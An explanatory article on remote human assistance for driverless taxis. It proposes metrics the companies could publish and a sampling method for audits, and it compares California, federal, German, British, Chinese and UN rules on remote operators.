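Waymo's headcount does not show how often its cars ask for help, though they may well ask far less often than Cruise's did. In February 2026, Waymo had about one hour of agent time for every 340 miles. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents did nothing else, they could have answered one request every 2.8 miles.

### Figures worth publishing

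Two invented fleets show why the public needs several figures. Each number is for 100,000 miles of driving, except the waiting time.

| Measure | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 2,000 | 200 |
| Answers the cars acted on | 500 | 180 |
| Wrong answers given | 5 | 9 |
| Wrong answers the cars acted on | 1 | 6 |
| Wait exceeded by one request in 100 | 40 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Stops of over two minutes in a live lane | 3 | 5 |

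Fleet A's cars ask for help ten times as often as fleet B's, but fleet B's cars act on six times as many wrong answers. Readers can also use the two rows on wrong answers to check the companies' promise that the ADS will refuse bad advice. Fleet A's cars rejected four of five wrong answers, while fleet B's rejected three of nine. Neither column includes cars that should have asked for help but didn't.

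The companies already have much of the raw material. Waymo, Tesla, May Mobility, Motional and Zoox all told Markey that they log their remote interactions, and Aurora records its sessions. To find the wrong answers, somebody has to compare a sample of these records with the video. That takes a large sample when mistakes are rare. If auditors check $n$ randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below

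$$\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that fewer than one in 1,000 answers is wrong, they would therefore need to check 3,000 without finding a mistake. The sample should include many questions about school buses, traffic lights and closed lanes, because thousands of correct answers about whether a car is clean would be little evidence of safety.

Companies should publish the longest waiting times and where those cars were standing, as well as the average. If 99 cars wait five seconds and one blocks a street for ten minutes, the average wait is only about 11 seconds.

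Under a 2024 decision, California's utilities regulator already collects part of this information, on two-minute stops like those Waymo counted during San Francisco's blackout. Waymo objects that only an expert reviewing each stop could tell for certain whether the car needed outside help, but experts could review a random sample instead. The two-minute cut-off is a bigger weakness, because it excludes a car that blocks an ambulance for 90 seconds but may include one that waits harmlessly at the kerb for three minutes.

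### California's new rules

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted an update to its autonomous vehicle regulations. Its press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), calls the update comprehensive. The California State Assembly (2026) describes it as the most significant change since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

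Under California's rules, the manufacturer receives the notice of a robotaxi's traffic violation whether the software or a remote agent made the mistake, so it cannot avoid a notice by blaming the agent. Police could not give a driverless car an ordinary ticket because California issues those to a licensed person, as the Department of Motor Vehicles explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Since July, an officer has been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the department then reviews. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

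The rules also set standards for remote staff, including licensing qualifications and training for remote drivers, according to Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and report system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles. The reports of stuck vehicles come closest to measuring remote help, but they would not include cases like the one in Austin, where a remote worker gave a wrong answer and the car kept moving.

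A separate law, SB 1246, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) gives the same time limit. Thirty minutes is very generous, since the Waymo that stopped in front of an ambulance after the Austin shooting was gone in under three minutes.

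In April, the bill had a more direct rule on staffing. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reported that it would limit how many vehicles one remote operator could monitor. Such a limit suits operators who watch cars continuously, but a maximum waiting time would work better for those who respond to requests for help, because a company could meet it by hiring more agents or by building cars that need less help.

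The utilities regulator could set such a limit for robotaxi services. After the blackout, the regulator asked Waymo whether there were other safety and reliability issues to consider. Waymo replied that the event raised none that needed to be addressed in the regulator's current rulemaking.

### Federal rules and other countries

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and Zoox says its crash reports would mention any part its remote staff played. But crash reports leave out remote staff's wrong answers when they cause no damage, though companies could learn from these mistakes before anyone gets hurt.

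NHTSA has already imposed conditions on Zoox's remote staff. The federal exemption for the company's purpose-built robotaxis expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. The agency could use those conditions as a starting point for the whole industry.

Germany has the most detailed rules on the person's role. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", who can approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and switch off the automated driving, but does not drive. A later ordinance requires the supervisor to have a technical qualification, and the keeper must insure the supervisor against liability. The Act doesn't specify how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee. It requires the keeper to store the number and times of approved manoeuvres, the commands sent from outside and details of the connection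 such as its latency. The federal motor authority can demand these records, but they don't automatically become public. American companies told Markey that comparable figures were too sensitive to share.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to take responsibility for journeys with nobody in charge on board. The Act also makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they require. It leaves much of the detail about operators, including their staffing, to later regulations.

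China's 2023 trial guidelines, issued by its transport ministry, allow fully driverless taxi services to use remote safety officers in approved areas, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty to cover its 3,000 cars in February, rather than the 70 it had. However, the Chinese officers' job may differ from that of Waymo's staff. Baidu's robotaxis launched with remote operators who could take control, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025). Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's approach, says both Baidu and WeRide use remote driving.

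The United Nations regulation on automated driving deals mainly with approving vehicles. It covers the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and reporting once the vehicles are on the road. Countries still have to decide who may work in an operations centre and how many cars each person may help.

### An audit against the industry's own standard

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of self-driving companies, published the industry's best practice on remote assistance in 2023. Aurora says it led the work on the definitions. The best practice covers training and how a remote assistant should respond to a request, and states that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (dynamic driving task).

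Koopman considers any conclusion that assistants have no safety role "simply false", because identifying a traffic signal is part of their task. That conclusion could still be true in the narrow sense that an assistant cannot steer or brake, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an assistant's wrong answer can do.

TÜV SÜD used this standard when it audited Waymo's remote assistance. The favourable result carries some weight because the auditors visited a remote centre and did not rely on documents alone. But they checked whether Waymo followed the industry's guidance, and a company can follow it fully while its agents sometimes give wrong answers.

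TÜV SÜD had also evaluated Waymo's programme for emergency services before Waymo (2025) announced this audit in November 2025. In December, San Francisco's dispatchers waited on hold with the company during the blackout. An audit of policies and ordinary operations could easily miss that weakness. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would simulate a blackout and call the emergency line unannounced. The auditor would also check a large random sample of agents' answers against the video and publish how many were wrong.
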